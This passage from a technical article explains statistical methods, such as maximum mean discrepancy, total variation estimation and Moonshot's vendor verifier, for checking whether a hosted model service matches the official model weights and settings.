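A results table should therefore state the precision. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which accompanied Moonshot AI's later model K2.6, gives three reference scores from the company's own service: 91.0 for reading text in images, 98.4 for competition mathematics and 78.8 for questions about images. It lists the sampling settings for each score but not the precision, and none of the scores measures refusals.

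### Testing a service from its replies

A provider that hosts an open model may round its weights, activations or cache without telling users. To check, a user can send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the reference weights, collect many replies from each and test whether both sets could come from the same distribution.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Gao and colleagues, develops tests of this kind. Its test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of replies within each set to the similarity between sets:

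$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E\,k(x,x')+\mathbb E\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb E\,k(x,y)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are replies from the reference, $y$ and $y'$ are replies from the service, and $k$ measures how similar two replies are. Suppose $k$ is 1 when two replies open with the same word and 0 otherwise. The reference opens with "Sorry" 80% of the time and "Sure" 20% of the time, while the service opens with "Sorry" 60% of the time and "Sure" 40% of the time. Two reference replies then match with probability 0.68, two service replies with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.56. The result is 0.68 + 0.52 − 1.12 = 0.08, whereas identical distributions would give 0. Shuffling the replies between the two sets many times shows how large a value chance alone produces.

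Gao and colleagues released a million replies from five models, including quantised, watermarked and hosted versions, to help others develop better tests. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that found the test less effective when a provider lowers the precision or substitutes another model only part of the time. Occasional substitution is hard to detect because it dilutes the difference. If one request in ten goes to a 4-bit copy, the total variation is a tenth of what it would be if every request did, and detecting it takes roughly a hundred times as many samples.

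*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known commercial models. It compared eight model configurations with the official services, using questions on mathematics and science and two sets of harmful requests. At one provider, the replies labelled GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed significantly from the official ones on both the mathematics and the science questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

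### How many queries an exact answer takes

A significance test can show that two services differ but not by how much, so Price and colleagues estimate the total variation distance between their distributions of whole replies. This distance is useful for safety because it limits how much the probability of any behaviour can differ between the services. If it is 0.03 for a prompt, the probability of a refusal can differ by at most 3 percentage points.

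If a service returns only sampled tokens, their method needs on the order of $n^2K/\varepsilon^2$ queries, where $n$ is the length of the reply, $K$ the number of tokens that can come next and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable error. If the service also returns token probabilities, the method needs on the order of $n/\varepsilon^2$. For replies of 200 tokens, 20 possible next tokens and an error of 0.1, that is 80 million queries without the probabilities and 20,000 with them, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

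The returned probabilities can vary even when the same query is repeated. Price and colleagues found that one common attention program gave identical results when it processed a query alone, but not when it processed the query together with other users' requests. Averaging repeated queries separates this noise from a real difference. With the same weights throughout, the estimated distance between two settings kept shrinking to the level of noise when both ran the same attention program, but settled at a positive value when they ran different ones.

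### Moonshot's vendor checks

Moonshot AI built a narrower test for companies that host its Kimi models. The test replays a fixed set of conversations in which the model can call tools, then checks whether it calls one and whether the call has a valid form. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives the official results for Kimi K2. Of 4,000 requests, 1,286 ended in a tool call on the standard service and 1,301 on the faster Turbo service, and every call was valid. The post's author then ran K2 in vLLM, got very different results and had to debug the tool calling.

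Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists results for Kimi K2 Thinking from 15 November 2025. The official service made 1,958 calls, Turbo 1,984 and the hosting company Fireworks 1,703. All the calls were valid. Fireworks made 13% fewer calls than the official service, which is more than chance would explain with about 4,000 requests, but the counts don't show the cause.

Equal counts could also hide calls on different prompts, so the verifier computes an F1 score, which measures how well the decisions to call a tool overlap. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* runs the check on 2,000 of the prompts. If the official service calls a tool on 1,000 of them, a vendor on 900, and both on 800, the score is

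$$F_1=\frac{2\times800}{1000+900}=84\%$$

A vendor that served the model faithfully still wouldn't reach 100%, because the test uses a sampling temperature of 1. If the model had a 50% chance of calling a tool on each prompt, two runs of the same model would score about 50%. Moonshot lists the similarity for its own Turbo service only as at least 73%.

The company's newer tool, released with K2.6, has six checks. The company had investigated complaints about poor benchmark scores and found that many cases involved wrong sampling settings. It also found widespread differences between its service and others that were harder to explain. Kimi now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 on its own service when the model reasons before answering. The first check therefore tests whether a vendor enforces the right settings, and the others cover images, mathematics, tool calls and programming.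 The mathematics test uses long replies to expose cache faults and quantisation damage that short tests miss. All six checks together take about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. None of them tests refusals, so a vendor could pass them all and still differ from the official service in which requests it refuses.

### What replies can't settle

Quantisation, a different chat template, other sampling settings or a software fault could each explain a vendor's missing tool calls. Tests can distinguish some of these causes. Suppose the reference gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the ratios between successive probabilities are 2 and 3. Halving the temperature squares both ratios, to 4 and 9. If a service raises every ratio to the same power, it has probably changed the temperature, whereas rounding would shift the ratios irregularly. If the service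 also accepts raw text without a template, and the difference disappears with raw text, the template is the likely cause.

Quantisation and software faults are harder to tell apart from outside the service. A user could make local copies of the model in several formats and see which one matches the service best, but a good match wouldn't prove that the provider uses that format. The decisive test is to run the provider's exact file in another program, which the user can't do without access to the file.

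To remove the doubt, a provider would have to publish the model file or a cryptographic hash that identifies it, the precision of the weights, activations and cache, and the calibration data. It would also have to disclose the server program and its version, the chat template and any sampling settings that it enforces. Because a service can change from one day to the next or send some requests to a cheaper copy, the provider would need to give the date of every change and state how it distributes requests. A hash doesn't prove that the server runs the file it identifies, so an independent inspector would have to check which file the provider's machines run.
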